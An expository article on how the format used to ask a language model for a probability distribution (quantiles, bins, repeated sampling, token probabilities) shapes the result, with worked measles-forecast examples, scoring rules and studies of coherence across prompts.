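# How the response format shapes probability distributions elicited from language models

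## The ways to get a probability distribution from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues the text it is given. People use these models to forecast events and estimate quantities, and they often want more than a single estimate. A health ministry ordering vaccine for next year wants to know the most likely number of measles cases and how likely three times that number is. A probability distribution over the number of cases gives both.

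A user can get a probability distribution from a language model by asking it to write out percentages, by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or by using a program to read the probabilities it computes for each possible next token. The response format is the way the user asks for the distribution or reads it off. Different formats often yield different distributions from the same model on the same question, and a user who sees only one can't tell whether another would have differed.

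### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or short groups of digits. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with logit zᵢ the probability e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws an end token or the text reaches a maximum length (*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, 2025).

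Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. In an example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased" and the candidates "cat", "ball" and "car" have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 the distribution sharpens to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 it flattens to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (The paper prints 0.90 for "cat" at T = 0.5 and 0.46 at T = 2, but its formula gives the values shown here.) At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The temperature therefore partly determines the width of any distribution estimated by sampling answers from a model.

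The network gets its probabilities from training. In the first stage, pre-training, it predicts the next token over a vast amount of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that after each prediction the network receives the correct token, whatever it predicted, and continues from there. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, which is lowest on average when the probabilities match the frequencies with which tokens follow such a context. The network therefore learns how texts continue. A high probability for "900" after a sentence about measles cases may reflect what the training texts report about measles, but it may also reflect writers' preference for round numbers.

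Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers train the model on example replies, on human preferences between replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or on rewards for correct results. This changes the token probabilities, and training on rewards need not preserve their spread. In one common set-up, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two replies start at 0.5 each and earn rewards of 1 and 0, the preferred reply ends up at 0.88 when β = 0.5. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) cites earlier survey work in which token probabilities were concentrated on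 a few answer choices, especially in models with RLHF.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the token probabilities at the answer depend on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so about 900 cases", the token "900" will have a probability close to 1 in the answer, and most of the variation in answers comes from which reasoning the model produces.

### The formats, on one question

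Suppose someone asks a model, "How many confirmed measles cases will the country report next year?" For each format, the table shows a request that could follow this question and a possible reply. All the numbers are invented.

| Format | Request | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles | "Give your 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles." | 300; 550; 900; 1,500; 2,600 |
| Interval | "Give a range that contains the number with 80% probability." | 300 to 2,600 |
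| Fixed-bin probabilities | "Give the probability of each range: under 500; 500 to 999; 1,000 to 1,999; 2,000 or more." | 22%; 33%; 29%; 16% |
| Histogram | "Spread 20 counters over the same four ranges." | 4; 7; 6; 3 |
| Named parameters | "Name a distribution and give its mean and standard deviation." | Lognormal, mean 1,280, standard deviation 1,300 |
| Repeated sampling | "Answer with one number", in 100 separate calls | 5 answers under 500, 60 from 500 to 999, 30 from 1,000 to 1,999, 5 of 2,000 or more |
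| Listed samples | "Write 30 values as if drawn at random from your distribution." | 700, 1,400, 450, 950 and so on |
| Token probabilities | "Answer with the letter of one range: A, B, C or D." | "B", with probabilities of 0.04, 0.81, 0.14 and 0.01 for the four letters |

In the first five rows, the model writes the distribution in its reply. This is a stated distribution, which papers often call "verbalized". Getting one takes a single call and a few dozen answer tokens, plus any reasoning before the answer, and it works with any model that returns text.

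A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. In the table, the 90% quantile is 2,600, so a tenth of the probability lies above 2,600. The 10% and 90% quantiles bound the central 80% interval. Forecasting studies often use this format for numerical questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which asks about future values in a simulated world, collects the same five quantiles as the table. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, asks the model for values at fixed levels such as the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asks for intervals, mostly at 90%, on 1,000 questions from the news.

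With fixed-bin probabilities, the asker chooses the ranges and has to guess beforehand where the plausible values lie. A yes/no event needs only two bins, so one percentage gives the whole distribution. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), for example, has models end with "Forecast: X%". The asker can also limit which percentages the model may choose. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers eight probabilities, labeled in the prompt either as whole numbers from 0 to 7 or as percentages (0.00%, 14.29%, and so on up to 100.00%). Another prompt in that paper asks for five candidate estimates of one probability, with weights that sum to 1, so the reply is a distribution over possible values of that probability.

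For a histogram, the model places 20 counters that each stand for 5%, so it cannot express a nonzero chance below 5%. The shortest reply names a distribution and its parameters, but the family of distributions then determines most of the shape. If the model had named a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it would have put about 16% of the probability on a negative number of cases. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses this format to test whether a model knows a distribution. One prompt describes repeated trials with a success probability of 0.551 and asks for the name and parameter of the distribution of the number of trials up to the first success.

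A stated distribution may not be well formed. Its percentages can sum to 104, or its 25% quantile can be higher than its median. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models distribute a traveler's preferences over 300 airports in one reply, then rescaled the probabilities and repaired or discarded malformed airport names. The model also samples a stated distribution token by token, so a second call may return a different one. Huang and colleagues sent each prompt up to 20 times and averaged the results.

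In repeated sampling, each answer comes from a separate call that doesn't contain the other answers. If the true share of answers in a range is 30%, the standard error of the counted share is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 calls, and halving it takes four times as many calls. Asking for a best estimate is different from asking for a random draw, because a forecaster with a very wide distribution could still give the same best estimate a hundred times. *Sample What You Say* opens its requests for draws with an instruction that the model simulates random draws from probability distributions. Some sampler settings drop unlikely tokens before the draw. The answers then follow a different distribution from the one that the network's own probabilities define, as Ilia and Aziz (2026) point out in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*.

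Listed samples require fewer model calls, since many draws fit in one reply. Meister and colleagues have the model write 30 answer letters in a row, and *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) asks for a hundred numbers. The draws are not independent, though, because each can depend on the earlier ones in the reply. For instance, the model can add a high value because the list has none yet. The estimated probabilities also move in steps of one thirtieth or one hundredth. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) names the small sample as a source of error in this format.

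For token probabilities, the asker usually gives each option a letter or digit and reads the probability of each at the position where the answer begins. One run of the network then gives the whole distribution. The software commonly reports the probabilities as natural logarithms (logprobs); a logprob of −0.21 is a probability of e^(−0.21), or 0.81. Numbers with several digits take more work. When each token is a single digit, the probability of "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given that "2" came first. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) computes it this way, and counts "2" as a complete answer only if the reply ends there, since otherwise "2" would include the probability of everything from 20 to 29. A standard interface returns alternative tokens only along the reply that the model produced, so if the reply starts with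 "9", the asker can't see how likely each digit was to follow a "1". Huang and colleagues, who had 300 airports to cover, judged both token probabilities and repeated sampling infeasible at the scale of their experiments and asked for stated distributions instead.

### Who can read the token probabilities

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and, with enough hardware, see the probability of every token. Companies that keep their models closed show much less through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests.

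OpenAI's *Create chat completion* endpoint returns log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the chosen token is not among them, the endpoint gives a placeholder of −9999 as its log probability. An answer option missing from the list has a small but unknown probability. The study of collective action used the top five tokens. If the valid answers among them held less than 0.90 of the probability, the study excluded that case from analyses that needed the full distribution. The endpoint can also return up to 128 replies to one request, which makes repeated sampling convenient, though the customer pays for the tokens in every reply.

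Access to the newest models is more restricted. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and logprobs settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow reasoning to be switched off. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has an interface for programs written for OpenAI's that ignores requests for logprobs and returns one reply per request, according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error for any temperature other than the default. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum why they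 had disappeared, and the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

For several of the strongest closed models, an outsider can use stated distributions, listed samples and repeated sampling at whatever temperature the provider has set, but not token probabilities. Experiments that compare these formats with token probabilities must therefore use open-weight models or older and smaller closed ones, so they can establish less about the models people consult most.

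### How to score a distribution

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. For N questions with intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ and true values yᵢ,

coverage = (1/N) Σ 1(lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ),

where 1( ) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a model gives 80% intervals for ten questions and six contain the true value, its coverage is 60%, and its intervals look too narrow (with only ten questions, this could still be bad luck). Coverage tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. It does not reward precision: as Qin and Andriushchenko note, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth.

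A good score should leave a forecaster nothing to gain from such tricks. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score for a yes/no event is the simplest example. It is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; lower is better. A forecast of 16% for 2,000 or more measles cases scores 0.0256 if the number stays below 2,000 and 0.7056 if it does not. Now take a forecaster who holds a probability of 30%. An honest report has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while a report of 10% has one of 0.25. Without the square the rule would be improper. The expected absolute error is 0.42 for the honest 30% and only 0.30 for a report of 0%, so the forecaster would do best to deny any chance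 of the event.

For an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the interval score, or Winkler score, is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) 1(y < l) + (2/α)(y − u) 1(y > u).

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* describes the interval score as the width of the interval plus a penalty proportional to the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The 80% interval from 300 to 2,600 has α = 0.2, so each case outside it adds 2/α = 10 points. With 1,000 actual cases, the score is the width, 2,300. With 2,900 cases, it is 2,300 + 10 × 300 = 5,300. The factor 2/α makes the rule proper. Raising the upper end by one case adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 2/α if the true value lies above it. These effects balance on average when the probability of a value above the upper end is α/2, which for an 80% interval is at the 90% quantile. Because large quantities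 would dominate an average of such scores, Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms. With natural logarithms, the miss at 2,900 scores 3.25.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to x. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx.

The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 800 cases and half on 1,200, and the truth is 1,000. The gap is 0.5 between 800 and 1,200 and 0 elsewhere, so the score is 0.25 × 400 = 100 cases. A forecast of exactly 1,200 would score 200, its absolute error. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes the CRPS as a generalization of absolute error to distributions. When a forecast consists only of quantiles, the weighted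 interval score approximates the CRPS. *Chimeric forecasting* defines this score as (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ) / (K + ½), where m is the median, K is the number of intervals, and ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. With 1,000 actual cases, the five quantiles in the table give (50 + 237.5 + 230) / 2.5 = 207.

All these scores need a true outcome. Total variation distance compares two distributions instead. For probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ on the same options, it is

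½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. Meister and colleagues use it to compare a model's distribution with the actual answers of a population, and it serves equally well to compare two formats. One limitation is that it ignores how far apart the options are: probability in the neighboring range counts as much as probability at the other end of the scale.

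An evaluator can use a proper score to determine which distribution was better on average. The score gives a forecaster a reason to be honest only if the forecaster is trying to improve it, and a model answering an ordinary prompt may never have been trained on a proper score.

In the invented table, the fixed-bin reply gives 2,000 or more cases a probability of 16%, while only 5% of the sampled answers are that high. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.28, and a ministry might well order different amounts of vaccine depending on which it saw. The gap could be an artifact, perhaps because the top range in the prompt suggested an outbreak or because the temperature and post-training narrowed the samples. It could also reflect the model's uncertainty, for example if its usual answer leaves out a risk that it can report when asked directly. We need evidence to decide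 between these explanations, and the answer may differ between pairs of formats.

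## What one consistent belief would look like in each format

A gap between two replies is a sign of inconsistency only if no single belief could have produced both. To see how large a gap one belief can produce, suppose a forecaster's exact belief about next year's measles cases in a small region is a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The natural logarithm of the number of cases then follows a normal distribution with mean ln 100 and standard deviation 0.5. Going up one standard deviation multiplies the number of cases by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and going down one divides it by the same factor, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 61 and 165 cases.

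Two formulas give nearly every reply. A quantile is 100 × e^(0.5z), where z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution. For the 95% quantile, z is 1.645, so the quantile is 228 cases. The probability of at most x cases is Φ(ln(x/100) / 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For x = 200, this is Φ(1.39) = 0.92, so the probability of more than 200 cases is 8%.

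| Format | Reply that matches the belief |
| --- | --- |
| Quantiles (5%, 50%, 95%) | 44; 100; 228 |
| Interval (80%) | 53 to 190 |
| Fixed-bin probabilities (0–50, 50–100, 100–150, 150–200, over 200) | 8%; 42%; 29%; 13%; 8% |
| Histogram (20 counters, same ranges) | 2; 8; 6; 2; 2 |
| Named parameters | Lognormal, mean 113, standard deviation 60 |
| Repeated sampling (100 random draws) | About 8, 42, 29, 13 and 8 draws in the five ranges, each give or take 3 to 5 |
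| Listed samples (30 random draws) | For instance 2, 13, 9, 4 and 2 draws in the five ranges |
| Token probabilities (one letter per range) | 0.08; 0.42; 0.29; 0.13; 0.08 |

### One best answer

If asked for a single best guess, the forecaster could reasonably answer 78 (the mode, or most likely number of cases), 100 (the median) or 113 (the mean). In a lognormal distribution with log standard deviation σ, the mode is the median times e^(−σ²) and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), so the three move apart as the uncertainty grows. The forecaster should say 78 if only the exact number wins a prize, 100 if the penalty is proportional to the absolute error, and 113 if it is proportional to the squared error. Few prompts mention a penalty, so a model's answers of 78 to one prompt and 113 to another may reflect the same belief.

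The most likely range depends on where the asker sets the boundaries. Among the ranges in the table, 50 to 100 is the most likely. If the ranges are instead "under 80", "80 to 120" and "over 120", their probabilities are 33%, 31% and 36%, so the forecaster should pick "over 120" even though the most likely number is 78.

Repeating the question doesn't recover the distribution either. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 90% chance of winning an election and the other 10%. If asked a hundred times to name the winner, the forecaster should name the favorite every time, because each switch lowers the expected number of correct answers. If the forecaster instead drew each answer at random from the belief, the probability of a hundred identical answers would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The identical answers therefore show that the forecaster isn't drawing at random, but they don't reveal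 whether the forecaster's confidence is 90% or 99%. Experiments with known targets are needed to test whether models can draw at random when asked to.

When the answer is itself a number, a forecast can draw on all the replies a model might give, not only the most likely one. The forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) asks a model for the probability of an event and reads the token probabilities of all the candidate numbers. It uses the probability-weighted average of those numbers as the forecast and their weighted standard deviation as the uncertainty. If the model would write "10%" with probability 0.6 and "30%" with probability 0.4, the most likely reply is 10%, but the average is 18%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The standard deviation measures how much the reply could vary, while the 18% already expresses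 the uncertainty about the event.

### From a few numbers to a whole distribution

Quantiles don't specify the distribution's shape between or beyond them, so the user has to assume one. If a user receives 44, 100 and 228 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and joins the points of the cumulative curve with straight lines, the probability of more than 200 cases is 5% + 45% × 28/128, or 15%, nearly twice the forecaster's 8%. Adding the 25% and 75% quantiles (71 and 140) lowers the estimate to 11%. A lognormal curve through the points would recover the 8%, but the user would have to know that the belief is lognormal.

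The quantiles give the total probability of more than 228 cases, 5%, but not how that probability is spread. Under the forecaster's belief, outbreaks in that tail average 286 cases, and a user who ends the distribution at 228 gives them no probability.

Fixed bins have the same trouble at an open end. If the user places each bin's probability at its midpoint and treats "over 200" as 200 to 250, the mean is 110. If the last bin runs to 400, the mean is 117. The median is 100 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how far out the top 8% lies. The same problem arises in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), which turns the prices of contracts on temperature ranges into a single forecast. The study spreads the probability evenly inside each closed range. For the open ranges, it assumes that each further degree gets 0.55 times the probability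 of the one before, which puts 95% of a tail within five degrees. Since the mean is sensitive to this choice, the study repeats its main results with the median. Anyone comparing a model's bins with its quantiles could likewise use only quantities that don't depend on the assumption about the tail.

Rounding also causes gaps. A forecaster who rounds each of the five bin probabilities to the nearest 5% states 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 10%, which sum to 105%. Matching these would take 21 counters, but the forecaster has only 20, so one bin must get one fewer. The resulting histogram has a total variation distance of 0.04 from the belief.

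### Random draws and temperature

With 30 draws, the chance that none exceeds 200 cases is 0.917^30, or about 7%. There is about a 15% chance that at least one of the two end ranges is empty. Across all five ranges, the total variation distance between the counted shares and the true probabilities averages roughly 0.13 for 30 draws and 0.07 for 100, by the normal approximation. Two sets of 30 draws from the same belief will typically differ by almost 0.2. A reported distance of 0.15 between listed samples and stated bins therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance expected from chance.

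A temperature of T changes the distribution itself, raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 70% and 30% become 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% and 16%. If the forecaster's five ranges are presented as five answer letters, the same temperature moves the most likely range from 42% to 60%. The top range, more than 200 cases, drops from 8% to 2%, or from one sample in 12 to one in 42. An asker who knows the temperature and has good estimates of all five shares can reverse the calculation. But a range that never appears in the sample still gets an estimate of zero, and if the model reasons before it answers, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning and no simple formula can reverse that.

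### Numbers made of several tokens

Reading the token probabilities avoids sampling error, but it can distort a numerical belief when the interface returns only the likeliest tokens. Suppose a model's token probabilities match the measles belief exactly and the model replies with a whole number of cases. If every number up to 999 is a single token, the likeliest token is "78", with a probability of 0.9%. An interface that returns the 20 likeliest tokens shows the numbers from 69 to 88, which together hold 18% of the probability. A user who rescales those 20 probabilities to sum to 1 gets a distribution that assigns zero probability to 100 cases, the median of the belief.

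Researchers have handled the missing probability in different ways. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models to put a number from 0 to 100 on phrases such as "very likely". OpenAI's models exposed only the top 20 tokens, so the researchers put the remaining probability in a leftover bin. They found that GPT-4's leftover tended to be large when words like "Given" and "The" were among the top tokens, because the model was about to start a sentence instead of giving a number. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) avoid guesswork by excluding cases below their 0.90 limit, but they note that a model that spreads its probability over many values may fall below it. The exclusions can therefore make the remaining models look more certain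 than the full set.

If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the asker uses the chain rule to find a number's probability, multiplying the probabilities of each digit given the digits before it, as with "23" earlier. In the measles example, a reply begins with "1" with probability 0.42. After "1", the next digit is "0" with probability 0.18. After "10", the next digit is "0" with probability 0.105, and after "100" the reply almost certainly ends. The probability of 100 is therefore 0.42 × 0.18 × 0.105 × 1, or about 0.8%.

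The end of the reply matters here too: the probability of "10" after two digits is 7.6%, and nearly all of it belongs to the numbers from 100 to 109. Belem and colleagues correct for this by taking the probability of a number and subtracting the probability that another digit follows it:

P(answer is i) = P(text begins with i) − Σⱼ P(text begins with i, then digit j).

The correction takes a lot of computing. Getting the distribution over the numbers from 0 to 100 took 101 model calls for one question, and 900 questions took about nine days with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The correction was therefore used for only a few smaller models.

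At temperature 0, the same distribution over numbers can produce different answers depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If each digit is a token, the model starts with "1", which has a probability of 42% because it covers every number from 100 to 199, while the numbers in the seventies together have only 9%. It then adds "0" and "0" and prints 100. If each whole number is a token, it prints 78, the most probable number.

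### Checks that need no true outcome

Some differences between a forecaster's answers can't come from a single belief, however the asker fills in the tails, and these can be detected before the number of cases is known. If a forecaster gives a 90% quantile of 190 cases, its probability of more than 190, when asked separately, should be 10%. The probabilities of 50 to 100 cases and of 100 to 150 should add up to the probability of 50 to 150. The probability of more than 200 cases can't exceed the probability of more than 150. Two wordings of the same question should also get the same answer.

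Even a single reply can break these rules. In an example from *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining* (2026), a forecast of a stock's opening price has a 10% quantile of 95, a median of 105 and a 90% quantile of 100. The median is above the 90% quantile, which is impossible in any distribution. Such crossing is common when a method treats each quantile level separately. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) adjusted human-built forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths one level at a time and got at least one crossed pair in 87% of the weeks on average. That experiment didn't involve language models, but asking a model for each quantile in a separate call can produce crossings for the same reason.

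Prediction markets show how consistent forecasts can be. On Polymarket, traders can bet that an event will happen by one of several deadlines, and a bet on a later deadline should never be cheaper than a bet on an earlier one. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) found this order reversed by more than two cents on the dollar on only 0.6% of the days it examined. Traders who notice a reversal can profit from it, and their bets correct the prices, whereas nobody corrects a model's answers across separate chats.

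The profit available to such a trader also measures incoherence. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins money whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities for a finite set of events agree with some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this to test models on stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two sum to only 0.7833, so a trader who buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide one gains (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011, in every outcome.

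Andrews and Sarkar define incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked. They prove that this equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, raising the first two answers by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent. The same calculation works across formats. If a model states a 90% quantile of 190 and then gives more than 190 cases a probability of 20%, the trader buys the event at 0.10 and sells it at 0.20, gaining 0.05 per unit staked.

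A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow passes all of these checks.

### What models do when the questions come separately

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The average incoherence ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Shifting each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by about a fifth of a percentage point would usually have made them coherent, a change that hardly matters to a user, while at least one of Mistral's answers usually had to move by about 20 points. Accuracy differed much less, with Brier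 scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

Even the best model was sensitive to the prompt. Irrelevant notes, such as one saying the user's phone battery was at 70%, usually raised its incoherence, by about a factor of ten in the worst cases. Telling it to start from the frequencies of past returns also raised its incoherence, while simply printing those frequencies lowered it. For its forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check for accuracy yet, its incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008.

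Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, report failures that look far more frequent. They took questions about world events from the benchmark ForecastBench and wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to 1, a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When each question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not.

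These rates partly reflect a strict standard. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation, even of one point, and all six thresholds in each nested series must be in order. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much stated probabilities vary when an identical prompt is repeated, and found an average standard deviation of about 0.10, with values from 0.04 to 0.17 depending on the model and data set. If two nested events have average probabilities 5 points apart and each answer has a standard deviation of 10 points, noise alone puts them in the wrong order 36% of the time. With six thresholds close together, at least one violation is very likely even if the model's average answers are in perfect order. Noise is a harder explanation to support for the examples with gaps of 20 points or more, but those are individual cases that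 the paper chose for illustration.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats each answer as a noisy reading of an underlying probability and counts a violation only when the gap exceeds a threshold from a statistical test. Without some such allowance, nearly all elicited probabilities fail consistency checks. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which derives probabilities from a model's internal activity, at most 0.2% of statement pairs satisfied four inequalities to within 10⁻⁸.

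Noise doesn't explain all of the incoherence, though. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes for 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, but its answers still contradicted each other, and averaging the passes reduced the incoherence only a little.

The strongest forecasting systems seem to do better on the plain rules. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, agents built on frontier models, which spend several minutes reading dozens of pages for each question, rarely fail logical checks outright but make subtler mistakes. In FutureSearch's illustration, an agent gives an 8% probability to Russia invading some European country other than Ukraine and 7% to it invading Austria. These numbers break no rule, but together they imply that if Russia invades any such country, it will almost certainly invade Austria. FutureSearch had a model repair such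 conflicts in the forecasts of nine agents and measured how far the probabilities moved. Agents whose forecasts needed less repair were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Because the repairs depend on what the model rates as plausible, this measure partly tests judgment about the world as well as strict coherence.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that common methods that reduced calibration error left violations of coherence unchanged. One of their tests uses questions that take two steps to answer. Getting the whole question right requires getting an easier question right, so confidence in the easier one should be at least as high, but models gave it lower confidence 31% of the time. Matta and colleagues also test whether confidence stays the same when a question is reworded. If it does and the answers still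 contradict each other, they attribute the contradiction to the model's beliefs. If rewording alone changes the confidence, the contradiction may come from how the question was asked.

### Separate questions and one joint reply

Most of the contradictions disappear when a model gives all its answers in the same query or chat. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 events in one query, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing less directly related events increased it. In Filbry and colleagues' experiment, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the chat.

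Fixed-bin probabilities and quantiles come in one reply, while answers to a set of yes/no questions about thresholds usually come in separate ones. The joint reply will look more like a proper distribution, but the model may have made its numbers consistent by arithmetic. After writing 35% for a blockade, it can subtract from 100 to get the probability of no blockade, whether or not 35% was a good summary of what it knows. Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared between chats. The effect of the phone-battery note suggests another possibility, that a common representation exists but small features of each prompt distort how the model converts it into a number. Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

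A joint reply can also have drawbacks, as Lei and Cooper (2026) show with a different task in *Elicitation Matters*. They gave six models two points on an unknown curve, told them the family of functions it belonged to, and asked for its values elsewhere. In the pointwise condition, they used a separate query for each location. In the joint condition, the model wrote all the values in one reply, so each could depend on the ones before it. Lei and Cooper collected 50 completions per condition at temperature 1, without letting the models reason first.

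The joint replies were smoother and more internally consistent, but they fitted the given points and the stated family of functions less well, apparently because early errors carried over to later values. They also responded less to information about uncertainty. A warning that two points don't determine the curve widened the spread of the pointwise answers, mainly where the data constrained the curve least, but had much less effect on the joint ones. The pointwise answers still formed recognizable curves, even though each came from a separate query.

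Joint replies could also combine high token probabilities with large differences between runs. In that case, the first values vary from run to run, but once they are written, each later value is nearly certain. Someone who looked only at the token probabilities in one reply would think the model was confident, even though comparing 50 replies would suggest it was unsure.

The two ways of asking can even agree on every individual value and disagree about the total. The variance of a sum contains the covariances of its parts:

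Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) + 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂).

Suppose a model forecasts measles cases in two neighboring regions, each with a standard deviation of 10. If we ask about each region separately and treat the answers as independent, the total has a standard deviation of about 14. If we ask about both together and the two numbers always rise and fall together, it is 20. A ministry that buys vaccine for both regions needs the second figure if outbreaks spread across the border, and asking about each region separately can't reveal it.

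### Checks between formats

Most of these tests ask for a stated probability and vary the event, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the format. A model stated its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100, chose one of five verbal labels, or decided whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0. With confidence p, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer, but the model passed in 26.8% of the cases in which it had stated 90 or more.

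The correlations between the three formats were also very low, from −0.07 to 0.25. They are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the passes, because 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate. The passes could also fit one consistent belief, since a model that weights losses more heavily than gains could pass at 90% confidence. But passing at 90% makes sense only if the model weights a wrong answer at least nine times as heavily as a right one, and the stated scoring penalizes a wrong answer only twice as much as it rewards a right one.

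For numerical quantities, the most direct check would be to ask a model for a 90% quantile, then ask in a new chat how likely the quantity is to exceed that number. No published test of language models appears to do this. Filbry and colleagues come closest with their nested thresholds, because probabilities for six values of the same quantity trace part of its cumulative curve, but they don't compare that curve with quantiles from the same model.

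Such a test would be inexpensive to run, but it would need repeated calls in both formats, so that a gap of 10 points could be compared with the variation within each format. It would also need thresholds that the model had not chosen, because mentioning 190 cases in a question may suggest that 190 is plausible and so raise the probability for a reason unrelated to quantiles. If, with these precautions, a model still regularly gave a 20% chance of exceeding its own 90% quantile, at least one of the two replies would be an inaccurate report of any single belief the model has, and we couldn't tell which from the inconsistency alone.

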